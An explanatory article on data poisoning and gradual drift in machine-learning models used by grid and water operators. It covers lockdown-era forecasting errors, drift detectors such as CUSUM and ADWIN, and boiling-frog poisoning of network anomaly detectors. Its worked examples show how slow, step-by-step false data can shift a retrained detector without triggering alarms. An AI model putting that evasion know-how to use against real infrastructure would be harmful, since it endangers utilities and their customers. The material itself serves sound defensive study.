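# Data poisoning and slow model drift in machine-learning systems for power grids and other infrastructure

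## Forecasting models, retraining, drift and poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate falsification of a machine-learning model's training data to change the model. Model drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs as real conditions diverge from the training data. Companies that run power grids, waterworks and other infrastructure keep retraining their models on fresh operating data because demand shifts, pumps wear and customers install solar panels, so a model trained three years ago no longer matches the current grid. Retraining corrects this drift, but it also lets anyone who can falsify the incoming data alter the model. If they alter it slowly enough, the result can look like ordinary drift.

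### The models and the decisions that rest on them

Most of these models are regressions, decision trees and fairly small neural networks that predict a number or classify readings as normal or abnormal. The best established is the load forecast, which predicts electricity demand and which operators use to decide which power stations run. ISO-NE, which runs the New England grid, calls it the most successful application of machine learning in grid operations. In September 2024, six system operators from Australia, North America and Europe met to compare their uses of AI. AEMO, the Australian operator, recorded that most of them were exploring machine learning for operational forecasting, partly to set reserves (spare generation for unexpected events).

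*Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on grid models, describes the problems caused by load forecasts that are too high or too low. If the forecast is too high, operators start generators that aren't needed or draw on storage. If it is too low, they have too little power ready and may have to cut customers off (load shedding).

ERCOT, the operator that handles 90 percent of Texas's electric load, describes its machine-learning forecasting tools in a white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). The tools forecast the charge in the grid's batteries and the consumption of large flexible customers two hours, a day and a week ahead. The main forecast is the average of seven models, and a separate neural network covers some extreme weather. The tools issue new forecasts every hour without retraining the models. In retraining, engineers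 or a scheduled program refit a model's parameters to a longer record.

Anomaly detectors compare each measurement with the value expected by a model of normal behaviour. If the difference, called the residual, exceeds a set detection threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Predictive maintenance applies much the same idea to wear. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, gives the example of a fictional generator whose owner wants 30 days' warning of a failure. The risk the owner lists is that a bad model leads the crew to replace sound equipment. A bad model could also leave a failing generator in service. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* describes another use, decision support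 for control-room staff.

Operational technology (OT) is the computers, controllers and sensors that run physical equipment. Engineers commonly picture a plant as a stack of levels, called the Purdue model, with the machinery at the bottom and the office network at the top. CISA places AI in that stack roughly as follows.

| Level | Equipment | What AI does there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplies the data from which models learn |
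| 1 | Local controllers | Small pretrained models spot local anomalies, balance load or hold a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory control systems (SCADA) and operator screens | Predictive models look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian (the plant's data archive) | Models predict maintenance needs and advise operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents handle workflow; other models analyse plant and office data together |

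A load forecaster does not fit neatly into one row, because it uses readings from the bottom of the stack and weather data from outside it.

### From the sensor to the refitted model

A substation meter reading passes through many stages before it influences anyone's decision, and somebody could change it at each one.

1. The meter turns a physical quantity into a number. A worn instrument gets it wrong without anyone intending it, and a person with access to the instrument can produce the same error on purpose.

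2. A controller sends the number to the SCADA system, and an intruder on that connection can replace 42 with 40. Grid operators have a check at this point. State estimation calculates the voltages and flows of the whole grid from many noisy measurements, so a reading that contradicts its neighbours stands out. False data injection is the falsification of grid measurements, usually so that state estimation accepts them.

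3. The historian stores the number, perhaps for years. An intruder who can write to the archive has no need to act at nine in the morning, and can alter months of history in one sitting. CISA accordingly tells owners to establish where their training data is and who can view, access or modify it.

4. A copy leaves the plant for the business network. CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data outward and the AI system has no standing connection back in. That protects the machinery from an intruder who arrives by way of the model. It does nothing for the truth of the number, since a one-way link carries 40 as well as it carries 42.

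5. Someone, or some script, joins the reading to outside data. ERCOT keeps submissions from market participants and data from vendors alongside its own meter records and telemetry. Load forecasters also fetch temperatures from weather services, which Agah and colleagues regard as an easy way in: in the 2019 work they review, an error of even one degree could throw the forecast well off.

6. A cleaning step fills gaps, discards outliers and sometimes attaches labels such as "fault" or "normal". False labels can enter here. The rule for discarding matters too, because whatever survives it counts as normal from then on. ERCOT calls much of its own data incomplete, inconsistent and dispersed, so an odd value has plenty of innocent company.

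7. The training program refits the model to the enlarged record. An attacker with access to the parameters or the training code can skip the data entirely. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, in its vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, calls control over the model and its parameters model poisoning, to keep it apart from data poisoning.

8. The refitted model takes in live readings, issues a forecast or an alarm, and an operator acts. A false live reading can mislead even a model with a spotless history.

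A false number can therefore do harm twice, first as a live input and again weeks later as training data. Bad inputs can also go undetected for a long time. ERCOT traced most of the anomalies it investigated in its market prices to erroneous input data for the program that dispatches generators, and it acknowledges that some issues could go unnoticed for more than six months under its existing rule-based checks. ERCOT describes these as errors rather than attacks, but an attacker's false data would face the same checks if it resembled such errors.

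### Two kinds of drift

Data drift is a change over time in P(X), the distribution of a model's inputs X. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between those inputs and the quantity Y that the model predicts, written as P(Y | X), the distribution of Y given X.

A load forecaster faces data drift when a hot summer brings more 35-degree days than the training years contained, even if demand on each such day is the same as before. If many households then buy air conditioners, demand on a 35-degree day rises, which is concept drift. This is harder to notice because the forecast is wrong even though the temperature record looks normal. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in attack detection for computer networks, where drift can leave the observed data looking the same but invalidate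 the boundary a detector draws between normal and hostile activity.

*Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models that keep learning, distinguishes sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. The 2020 lockdowns caused sudden drift in electricity demand, and the seasons cause recurring drift. Gradual and incremental drift, which the survey defines in nearly the same way, are both slow, and a patient attacker would imitate such slow change. The survey also lists sensor degradation among the ordinary reasons a model trained once on a fixed dataset stops working.

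### One tank, three sensors

For example, a water tank might have a level sensor and a detector that checks its readings. The detector calculates the expected level from the metered flows in and out, and raises an alarm when the reading differs from it by more than 5 centimetres. Every week, a program refits the detector on the past week's data. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

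An ageing sensor in a water tank might read a centimetre lower each week. A detector that is never refitted would show a residual of 6 centimetres in the sixth week and raise an alarm, and a technician would recalibrate the sensor. A detector that is refitted every week treats the previous week's error as normal, so its residual stays at about 1 centimetre and it raises no alarm. After half a year, the tank holds 26 centimetres more water than the sensor indicates. This is drift, since nobody has attacked the system, and retraining has hidden a fault that it should have helped to find.

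Suppose instead that the sensor works properly, but an intruder spoofs it for one hour. The intruder opens an unmetered drain and sends the detector the water level it predicts, so the water falls without triggering the alarm. This is evasion, which means falsifying a trained model's input to make one prediction wrong without changing the model. Once the hour ends, the detector works as well as it did before. The false readings enter the archive, but they cover only one of the 168 hours in that week's training data.

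In the remaining version, the intruder raises the sensor's false reading by one more centimetre each week. Each reading passes as normal and goes into the next refit, so the range that the detector classes as normal shifts with the false readings. Poisoning in steps small enough to pass each time is called slow poisoning, or a boiling-frog attack. The possible step size depends on how much older data each refit retains, which researchers first calculated for detectors on computer networks.

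The ageing sensor and the slowly spoofed one give identical readings, so no test that looks only at that series can tell them apart. Distinguishing them takes outside evidence, such as a second sensor, a maintenance record or a dipstick reading. An attacker also chooses the direction and speed of the drift, and can stop it at 26 centimetres because the plan required that amount. Wear is not planned, though over a few months it can look deliberate.

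Agah and colleagues describe evasion and poisoning with one formula. The attacker looks for a small change δ that maximizes L(θ, x + δ, y) without triggering the checks for bad data. Here x is the model's input, y the output, θ the parameters, and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. In evasion, θ is fixed and δ is added to the live input. In poisoning, δ is added to the training data, so θ depends on δ and the errors appear later, on unaltered inputs. They found far more research on evading grid models than on poisoning them, which they attribute to researchers assuming that training is secure. They also found that poisoning and false data injection overlap in the literature. The simplest way to distinguish the two is by target. False data injection targets measurements and any calculation that uses them, and it becomes poisoning when a model is trained on the result.

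### Four questions about an attacker

Poisoning results can only be interpreted alongside a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. For example, an experiment in which the attacker can rewrite the whole archive is of little use for judging the risk from an attacker who controls one household meter. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's capabilities, knowledge and goals, among other things. For slow poisoning, the threat model must also account for time.

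An attacker may control one sensor, a weather feed, the labels or a share of the meters, or may have write access to the historian. NIST defines data poisoning as control over a subset of the training data, by inserting or modifying samples. The size of that subset often determines whether an experiment resembles an attack a utility would face.

Agah and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the intruder has the original data, from black-box attacks, in which the intruder has to estimate it, for instance by querying the forecasting model and observing its output. Intruders do collect this kind of information. Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton’s Grid*, a security vendor's account of its own client, describes a group that broke into the network of a small public utility in Massachusetts to gather data on its OT systems. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled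 in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* attributes the intrusion to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group. Pooling a plant's data to train a model makes the data more valuable to steal, and CISA warns that attackers could use it to target the engineering more precisely.

NIST lists three broad goals for an attacker: to make a system unavailable, to make it produce wrong results that suit the attacker, or to extract private information. The third hardly matters for drift. For the other two, a poisoner might want a detector that misses one particular event, a load forecast that is biased low, or a detector that raises so many false alarms that staff switch it off. The last is probably the easiest to achieve and the easiest to notice.

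The intruders at the Massachusetts utility went undetected for more than 300 days, according to MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*. In that time, a model would be refitted more than forty times on a weekly schedule, or nine or ten times on a monthly one. According to the same account, the separation between the utility's networks kept the intruders out of the OT network, so they lacked the control over sensors that the tank attack requires. Their reported aim was to collect information, so the case shows how long intruders can keep their access but is not evidence of poisoning.

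### Stale or teachable

Utilities can't train a model once and leave it unchanged for long. ERCOT writes that its models need continuous tuning because the grid is evolving, at times very fast. CISA lists model drift among the risks of AI in operational technology and advises owners to keep updating their models with new plant data and to protect that data against poisoning. Both pieces of advice are sound, but they are in tension, because the retraining that keeps a model from going stale also lets anyone who can write to its data influence what it learns.

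Freezing the tank's detector would catch the slow attack in the sixth week. But after the utility replaced a pump or recalibrated a flow meter, the frozen detector would also raise an alarm every week, and operators who get false alarms every week stop reading them. Refitting less often, or on a longer history, gives some resistance to the attack but leaves the model wrong for longer after each real change. The utility could also refit only when a drift detector, a statistical test, signals a change in a data stream or in the model's error. Michel and colleagues identify a weakness of this approach in network security, where the adversary chooses when the change happens, so a defender who measures first and reacts afterwards is always late.

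They propose scoring each input by how far it has moved since the previous step and how far it has moved since the beginning, so that a slow drift in one direction cannot be mistaken for stability. For the tank, the first distance would be 1 centimetre and the second 26 centimetres. The second would prompt someone to check the sensor, and it would be the same whether wear or an intruder caused the drift.

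## The 2020 lockdowns: innocent drift in electricity demand

In March 2020 governments closed workplaces and told people to stay at home, and within days electricity demand no longer matched the models' forecasts, although nobody had falsified any meter readings. The cause and dates of the drift were public, which is rare, so the lockdowns are a good reference case for how genuine data depart from a model.

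### How demand changed

Enedis, which runs most of France's local power lines, estimated the overall fall at about 10 percent. Consumption by small and medium-sized firms fell 20 percent. Households and the smallest businesses together used as much as before, because higher use at home offset the cutbacks by businesses. The effect grew during the first week and then levelled off. Over the whole year, consumption fell only 3.5 percent after correction for weather, according to RTE's *Bilan électrique français 2020* (2021), the annual review by the French transmission operator.

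In Great Britain, demand was at times 20 percent lower than National Grid ESO, then the system operator, would otherwise have expected. On 28 June it fell to 13.4 gigawatts, below the previous record low of 15.8. Demand fell less in California. CAISO's *COVID-19 Impacts to California ISO Load & Markets* (2020) gives an average reduction of 2.4 percent on weekdays, and up to 5.0 percent in peak hours.

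The timing of demand changed too. At PJM, which runs the grid in parts of the US mid-Atlantic and Midwest, the morning peak came one to two hours later than the models predicted, according to S&P Global. Forecasters at ISO-NE, New England's grid operator, compared the new pattern to a snow day. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) showed that the weekday demand pattern in France and Italy came to resemble a Saturday's.

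This was concept drift, so a check on the calendar and temperature inputs would have found nothing wrong. Weather can make such a change look bigger than it is. French consumption in November 2019 was 10 percent higher than in November 2020, when a second lockdown was in force, but November 2019 was also colder. After correcting for weather, RTE (2021) put the fall at 2.5 percent.

### How far the forecasts missed

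Obst and colleagues worked for EDF, France's main electricity supplier, whose leading forecasting tool is a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM predicts demand as a sum of smooth curves, one for each influence, such as temperature or time of year. The researchers trained one on data from 2012 to August 2019. Its average error was 1.39 percent of demand from September 2019 to mid-March 2020, 4.83 percent in the first month of lockdown and 3.12 percent from mid-April to early June. These errors are slightly lower than they would be in real use, because the researchers gave the model observed temperatures and a working forecaster has only predicted ones.

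Models trained on normal years also kept predicting too much demand, most visibly in the early morning. Invenia's *Impacts of statewide lockdowns on the United States power grid* (2020) found that forecasts by PJM, MISO (which serves much of the central United States) and the New York operator had their largest errors at 6 a.m., when they included demand from a rush to work that no longer happened. MISO's forecasting manager told E&E News, in *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'*, that his team had never seen load change so continuously from one day to the next.

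Britain's grid operator also missed forecasting targets in 2020, although it met the one for April. National Grid ESO's *ESO Forward Plan 2020-21 Monthly Reporting* (2020) gives an average day-ahead error of 598 megawatts for that month, better than the target of 654. Targets differed by month, and April's was loose because Easter and the clock change make the month hard to forecast in any year. The operator missed its June target. It missed again in August, with an error of 510 megawatts against a target of 447, according to Current's *National Grid ESO fails to hit benchmarks as COVID-19 and extreme weather*.

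The operator's preparation probably helped in April. In March it had drawn up lockdown scenarios and compared them with other European countries. For forecasts up to 13 weeks ahead, its staff mainly extrapolated from the most recent week, one of them explained in npower Business Solutions' *Managing energy demand over lockdown*.

Balancing the system was expensive during this period even though forecasts were good. National Grid ESO's *ESO Forward Plan 2020-21 Quarterly Reporting* (2020) reports a balancing cost of £159 million for May, against a benchmark of £48 million. The operator attributes most of this cost to the low demand itself, which left too few large power stations running to keep voltage and frequency stable, so the whole sum should not be attributed to model drift.

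### What adaptive models recovered

Obst and colleagues kept the GAM's curves as they were and gave each curve a multiplier that could change over time. They adjusted the multipliers with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that moves and that can be observed only through noise. It assumes:

demand_t = θ_t · f(x_t) + noise of variance σ²

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + a random step of variance Q

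Here f(x_t) contains the values of the curves and θ_t contains the multipliers. Once the true demand is known, the filter changes θ by the forecast error times a gain. For a model with only a constant term, the gain is P / (P + σ²), where P is the current uncertainty about θ. If P equals σ², the gain is one half, so a forecast that was 6 gigawatts too high lowers the next one by 3 gigawatts. If P has shrunk to one ninth of σ², the gain is one tenth and the correction is 0.6 gigawatts.

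Q controls how far P can shrink. If Q is zero, P falls with every observation until the model barely reacts to new data. A larger Q keeps the model responsive in both quiet and unusual periods.

| Model (average error, percent) | Sept 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GAM | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0 | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
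| Kalman filter, Q fitted to earlier years | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| The same, with one large Q on the lockdown date | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| GAM adjusted only from Italian data | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Weighted mix of models | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

Setting a large Q on the lockdown date accounted for almost one percentage point of the improvement in the first month, but a person had to supply that date. The Italian data gave France a week's head start and cut the root mean square error on the first two days from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and the correction based on it began to make the French forecasts worse. The mix of models did best in the first month, partly because it included a crude forecast that treated every day as a Saturday and was too low when the others were too high. By May the errors were close to normal.

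A competition the following year tested adaptation more strictly. In *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition*, Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues (2022) describe how entrants forecast a city's hourly demand 16 to 40 hours ahead for 30 days in January and February 2021, and received each day's true figures only after submitting. Predicting first and training afterwards, which Cabrera Martin and colleagues call prequential evaluation, is fairly close to how a control room works. Of the twenty teams that finished, only nine clearly beat a benchmark that copied demand from the most recent day of the same type. All the teams used recent days to retrain or update their models.

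The winners, de Vilmarest and Goude, were two of the three EDF researchers. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition on Post-covid Day-ahead Electricity Load* (2021) reports their results. A linear model trained before 2020 had an average error of 22.8 megawatts. A Kalman filter with a large Q reduced the error to 11.2 megawatts, about 1 percent of the city's average load of 1.1 gigawatts, and a weighted mix of 28 models reduced it to 10.9. Florian Ziel, who came third, also combined many models, using the method in his *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021). He finished 1.05 megawatts behind the winners on the leaderboard in Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*.

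Adapting a model could also increase its error. One setting, which allowed a single jump in March 2020 and assumed no movement afterwards, raised a small neural network's error from 16.7 to 35.4 megawatts. Human judgement did not reliably help either. De Vilmarest and Goude kept changing their procedure during the competition and finished with an error of 10.84 megawatts. They later calculated that the error would have been 10.51 megawatts if they had made no changes.

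One of their manual corrections shows how an unusual day can affect a later forecast. Their models used the load from a week earlier as an input. Demand on 5 February was unusual, so on 12 February they corrected the recorded load for the 5th before forecasting. The recorded value was true but would have spoiled the forecast, and a false value would enter the models by the same route. Likewise, the large Q that let the models follow the lockdown would let them follow falsified readings. The experiments included no attacker, so they do not measure how far the models would follow such readings.

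### Four drift detectors

The models above updated continuously. A drift detector could instead supply the date that Obst and colleagues entered by hand. Four drift-detection methods are common.

**CUSUM**, short for cumulative sum, adds up whatever part of the error exceeds routine variation:

S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + x_t - m - k), with an alarm when S_t > h

x_t is today's error, m its normal average, k an allowance for routine variation and h the alarm level. Suppose x_t is the amount by which a forecast exceeded demand, in percent, with m = 0, k = 1 and h = 5 (invented figures). If a lockdown pushes the error to 4 percent a day, S is 3 on the first day and 6 on the second, and the alarm goes off. An error of 1.5 percent adds half a point a day and triggers the alarm on day 11.

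A constant error of 0.8 percent adds 0.8 - 1 = -0.2, which the formula replaces with 0, so S stays at 0 however long the error lasts. On a 50-gigawatt system, the forecast is then 400 megawatts too high every day. Real errors vary, so S does move a little. For example, errors of 1.8, -0.2, 2.3 and -0.7 average 0.8 and take S to 0.8, 0, 1.3 and 0. A run of high errors could eventually push S past 5, but the shift usually goes unnoticed. A smaller k would catch it but would also produce more false alarms. Detecting forecasts that are too low requires a second sum with the signs reversed.

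**Page-Hinkley** replaces the fixed m with the running average of all errors so far, x̄_t:

U_t = U_(t-1) + x_t - x̄_t - δ, with an alarm when U_t - min(U_1, …, U_t) > λ

δ does the work of k, and λ that of h. With a fixed average the test would be almost the same as CUSUM. The running average is convenient when nobody knows what a normal error is, but a slow drift pulls it along. Suppose the error starts at 0.1 percent and grows by 0.1 every day. CUSUM with the settings above raises an alarm on day 20. Page-Hinkley with the same settings, started on the same day, takes until day 35.

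**DDM**, the drift detection method, is for models that classify, such as an intrusion detector. It tracks the share of wrong answers so far, p_t, and the standard error of that share:

s_t = √(p_t(1 - p_t) / t)

DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of the error rate p_t and its standard deviation s_t when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when p_t + s_t reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min. If a classifier gets 5 percent of its first 1,000 readings wrong, s is about 0.7 percentage points and the drift threshold is about 7.1 percent. If its error rate then doubles to 10 percent, DDM needs roughly 400 more readings to declare drift. DDM also needs somebody to know which answers were wrong, which can be difficult in practice. A load forecaster learns the true demand the next day, but a plant may never find out that its intrusion detector missed an intrusion.

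**ADWIN**, for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values and tries every way of cutting it into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. It drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

ε = √( (1/(2M)) · ln(4n/δ) ), where 1/M = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and n = n₀ + n₁

The values must lie between 0 and 1, and δ here is the tolerated rate of false alarms. With δ at 0.01 and 100 values in each part, the averages must differ by 0.34 before ADWIN reacts. With 10,000 values in each part, a difference of 0.04 is enough. While the average stays stable, the window grows and ADWIN can detect smaller changes. After a change, it discards the old values and starts again from the new level.

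### Fixed and rolling baselines

The choice of formula probably matters less for slow drift than what the detector compares the data with. Suppose the error again grows by 0.1 percent a day, and the utility refits its forecaster every Sunday, fully absorbing the change each time. A CUSUM that measures errors against the latest refit receives 0.1 percent on Monday, 0.7 percent the next Sunday, and 0.1 percent again the day after. The error never exceeds k, so S stays at 0. After ten weeks, demand is 7 percent away from the original model's forecast and the CUSUM has raised no alarm. It would have raised one on day 20 if it had measured errors against the original model.

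Some operators had a fixed reference in 2020. CAISO reran its forecasting model with the actual weather and the correct day type to estimate what load would have been without a stay-at-home order. It attributed the gap between this estimate and actual load to the order, because the gap was outside the model's normal range of error. Enedis did much the same with a model calibrated on the previous five years. A fixed reference also shows when a change has reversed. By July, CAISO found little or no reduction left, whereas a rolling baseline would have treated the recovery as more drift.

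Cabrera Martin and colleagues use two measures to separate these cases. Drift magnitude is the distance between the starting and current distributions, and path length is the sum of all the steps between them. For California in July 2020, the magnitude was small again, but the path length was not.

A fixed reference keeps raising alarms after a real change, as the frozen detector on the water tank did. In April 2020 a detector tied to the Enedis model would have raised an alarm every day, and it could not have picked out a second problem. Enedis put its model's error at about 1 percent either way, so a false reduction of half a percent would have been hidden within the known 10 percent drop. Later changes also add to earlier ones. RTE noted that the effects of the first French lockdown had not worn off by the end of October, when those of the second began to add to them.

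The New York operator ran a separate COVID model alongside its production model, and Alonge and Edelson (2020) compare the two models' errors in *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions*. A utility could make a similar arrangement permanent, using a retrained model to forecast and a frozen one to raise the alarm. Somebody would still have to decide when to replace the frozen model, which means deciding that the change so far is genuine, though in 2020 that was clear without investigation.

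### Solar panels, cars and data centres

Most of the drift that utilities face in 2025 and 2026 has no such public start date. Rooftop solar panels are one example. A household with panels draws only the difference between what it uses and what it generates, so, as de Vilmarest and Goude point out, its net demand depends heavily on the weather. Each new installation slightly lowers demand at noon on sunny days but doesn't change demand after dark. National Grid ESO was already finding in 2019–20 that the changing mix of generation made demand harder to forecast.

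Electric cars add demand whenever their owners plug them in, and a new night tariff can shift that demand by several hours even if the number of cars stays the same. Data centres add demand in large steps. In a city like the one in the competition, a 100-megawatt data centre would add a lasting 9 percent to average load, nearly the size of the lockdown effect on the French local grid. A data centre would also be the easiest of the three to verify, because it cannot connect without the utility's agreement. Cars are the hardest, because many owners charge from an ordinary socket without telling anyone.

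Recent demand figures let a forecaster follow these changes, and current models rely on them heavily. *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (2026) compared ten machine-learning models and found that past demand was the most important group of inputs for the best of them, although weather and calendar alone explained 85 to 88 percent of the variation. In the same comparison, adding COVID-19 indicators made forecasts for the later test period worse, because the models had learned a connection between the epidemic and electricity use that no longer held. The pandemic readings are accurate, but a utility that retrains on them still has to decide how much weight to give them.

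## Early network anomaly detectors: the mathematics of gradual poisoning

Most of the theory of slow poisoning comes from computer security. Between 2005 and 2012, a few researchers studied detectors that relearn what normal network traffic looks like while they run. The detectors need to relearn because traffic changes with the time of day and the software people use.

### A detector on a network backbone

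In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned a detector of unusual traffic volumes and then built a version that resisted the poison. The detector was meant to notice denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. Nelson's dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), describes the experiments. The team used traffic from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 nodes and 15 links. Traffic can enter at any node and leave at any node, which makes 144 flows.

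It defined normal by principal component analysis (PCA). Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, and PCA finds the few directions along which a training week's traffic varied most. The detector treats movement along those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much is left over:

‖(I − PPᵀ)(y − ȳ)‖² > q

Here y is the current traffic on every link, ȳ is its training average, q is the detection threshold, and the columns of P are the normal directions. The left side is the squared length of the residual.

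A PCA detector treats a direction as normal because traffic varied along it, regardless of who caused the variation. An attacker who controls one node can therefore send junk traffic, called chaff, along the flow they plan to flood later. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), a two-page forerunner of the Antidote study, a single compromised node made a later flood up to six times as likely to escape detection. The attacker added chaff throughout the week of traffic used to train the detector, then launched the flood the following week. Giving the detector more principal components did not help.

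Suppose legitimate traffic has a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 at right angles to it. PCA treats the first direction as normal, so the residuals of legitimate traffic have a standard deviation of 1. A flood of size 10, at 45 degrees to both directions, leaves a residual of 7.1 and sets off the alarm. Over a week, the attacker adds independent chaff with a variance of 99 along the flood's direction. This turns the normal direction 22.5 degrees towards the flood, reducing the flood's residual to 3.8. The chaff also raises the standard deviation of the residuals to 5.5, and the threshold rises with it. The flood's residual has therefore fallen from about seven standard deviations to 0.7.

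Sending that much chaff in one week might attract notice. In the slow version, the attacker starts with a little and increases the amount every week, while the detector retrains each week on the traffic it has accepted. The team called this a Boiling Frog attack, after the story that a frog will sit in water until it boils if the heat rises slowly enough. Another group used the same image that year. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012), presented in Athens in September 2009, applied it to systems that assign coordinates to computers on a network. *Can’t Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) later used the name in work on neural-network detectors in industrial plants.

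The Antidote paper tested weekly growth factors of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.15. Nelson reports that with the two faster schedules, the detector missed a significantly larger share of floods within a few weeks. The two slower schedules took many weeks to reach the same result but were stealthier. Chaff that grows by 15 percent a week doubles in five weeks, while at 1 percent a week it takes 70. Over the roughly 43 weeks that intruders stayed at the Massachusetts utility, chaff growing at 1 percent a week would increase by only about half, while at 5 percent it would reach about eight times its original size. A very slow attack is therefore hard to detect but may need more time than most intruders get.

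Antidote, the repaired detector, replaced PCA with a robust variant called PCA-GRID. Like PCA, PCA-GRID looks for the directions of greatest spread, but it measures spread in a way that a minority of extreme values barely affects. Antidote also uses a different threshold formula, because the usual one would have flagged too much normal traffic. On clean data the two detectors did about equally well. With 10 percent chaff, the original became much worse at separating floods from normal traffic, and Antidote only slightly worse. The comparison covered the whole range of threshold settings, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a particular one.

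PCA had a weak spot that had little to do with the amount of chaff, because extra traffic on the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles consistently left a small residual. PCA-GRID left larger residuals on nearly all flows, although both methods had some weakness on one flow at Washington. These results come from simulated attacks on one network's recorded traffic, and this kind of robustness depends on most of the data being unpoisoned. If chaff were present most of the time, a robust method would have no basis for treating it as an outlier.

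### How far false points move a mean

PCA is hard to analyse, so the exact results concern a simpler detector. Nelson had helped to build a system at Berkeley that detected e-mail viruses, and he writes that its designers never considered that somebody might contaminate its training data. He asked how many false data points an attacker would need in his 2005 master's thesis, and again with Anthony Joseph in 2006. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, extended the answer to detectors that discard old data. They also credit *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, with an analysis of detectors that keep all their data.

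The detector stores the mean of n honest points and accepts a new point only if it lies within distance r of that mean. Accepted points go into the mean, and r stays fixed. Detectors of this type are crude, but engineers have used them on jet-engine vibration and wireless sensor networks as well as on network traffic. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in the journal version of their paper, defend the fixed radius by arguing that operators usually set it by hand after looking at alarms. If the program refitted the radius, the attacker would have a second thing to poison, as with the rising threshold in the PCA example.

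The attacker can add points but can't alter old ones, and wants the detector to accept a reading that now lies outside its radius r. The best move is to place each new point at distance r from the current mean, in the direction of that reading. The detector rejects anything farther out, and anything nearer moves the mean less.

Suppose first that the detector never forgets. When the k-th false point arrives, it becomes one of n + k points, so it moves the mean by r/(n + k). The total movement after k false points is

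r · (1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+k)) ≈ r ln(1 + k/n)

A shift of distance d takes about k = n(e^(d/r) − 1) points. That number grows exponentially with d because each new point carries less weight as the history gets longer.

Suppose instead that the detector gives every new point the same weight, 1/n, and reduces the weights of older points so that the weights still sum to 1. Each false point at the edge then moves the mean by r/n, however many came before it, so k false points move it by kr/n. With n = 1,000, the two rules compare as follows.

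| Shift of the mean | False points if nothing is forgotten | False points if each has weight 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5r | 147,400 | 5,000 |
| 10r | 22 million | 10,000 |

At one reading an hour, the 5r shift takes seven months with forgetting and nearly 17 years without it. The difference is minor for small shifts.

The most familiar way to forget old data is a sliding window, which drops the oldest reading whenever a new one comes in. Kloft and Laskov treat it as essentially equivalent to the 1/n rule, and the number of points an attacker needs is still proportional to the distance. But the attacker needs fewer points to cover the same distance, because the oldest reading lies well behind the current mean and dropping it pushes the mean further forward. The 5r shift takes only about 2,700 points. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping whichever stored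 point was most similar to the new one, hoping that keeping more varied data would make the mean harder to move. In simulations with 100 stored points, the attack still advanced linearly. It went faster as the number of measured quantities rose, and with many of them this rule protected the detector less well than the plain 1/n rule.

These figures assume that the detector updates after every reading. Many utilities retrain on a schedule, and Nelson worked out what that does to the detector that never forgets. If the attacker has T retrainings to work with, he needs at least

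n(1 − d/(rT))^(−T) − n

points. For the 5r shift that is about 191,000 with 52 weekly retrainings and just over a million with ten. With five or fewer it is impossible, because everything sent between two retrainings has to lie within r of the same old mean, which can therefore move by less than r each time.

By these numbers, a mean that never forgets is harder to poison, but it also follows real changes more slowly. After a small, real jump in demand, the forgetting mean covers 90 percent of the distance in about 2,300 readings. The mean that never forgets needs 9,000 if it started with 1,000 points, and 900,000 if it started with 100,000. The Kalman filters in the French lockdown forecasts differed in much the same way, with Q = 0 resembling the mean that never forgets and a large Q the one that does. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large n as a compromise. Doubling n doubles both the number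 of false points needed to poison the detector and the time it takes to follow a real change.

### When only some of the points are false

So far we have assumed that the attacker supplies every new data point. That fits an intruder who controls the only level sensor on a tank, but not someone sending requests to a busy website, where legitimate data keep arriving and pull the mean back.

Let a share v of new points be false and the rest honest, with the honest ones averaging 0, where the mean began. Assume for now that the detector accepts all honest points. If the mean has reached m, a false point moves it forward by r/n and an honest one moves it back by m/n on average. The expected movement per point is

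(1/n) · (vr − (1 − v)m)

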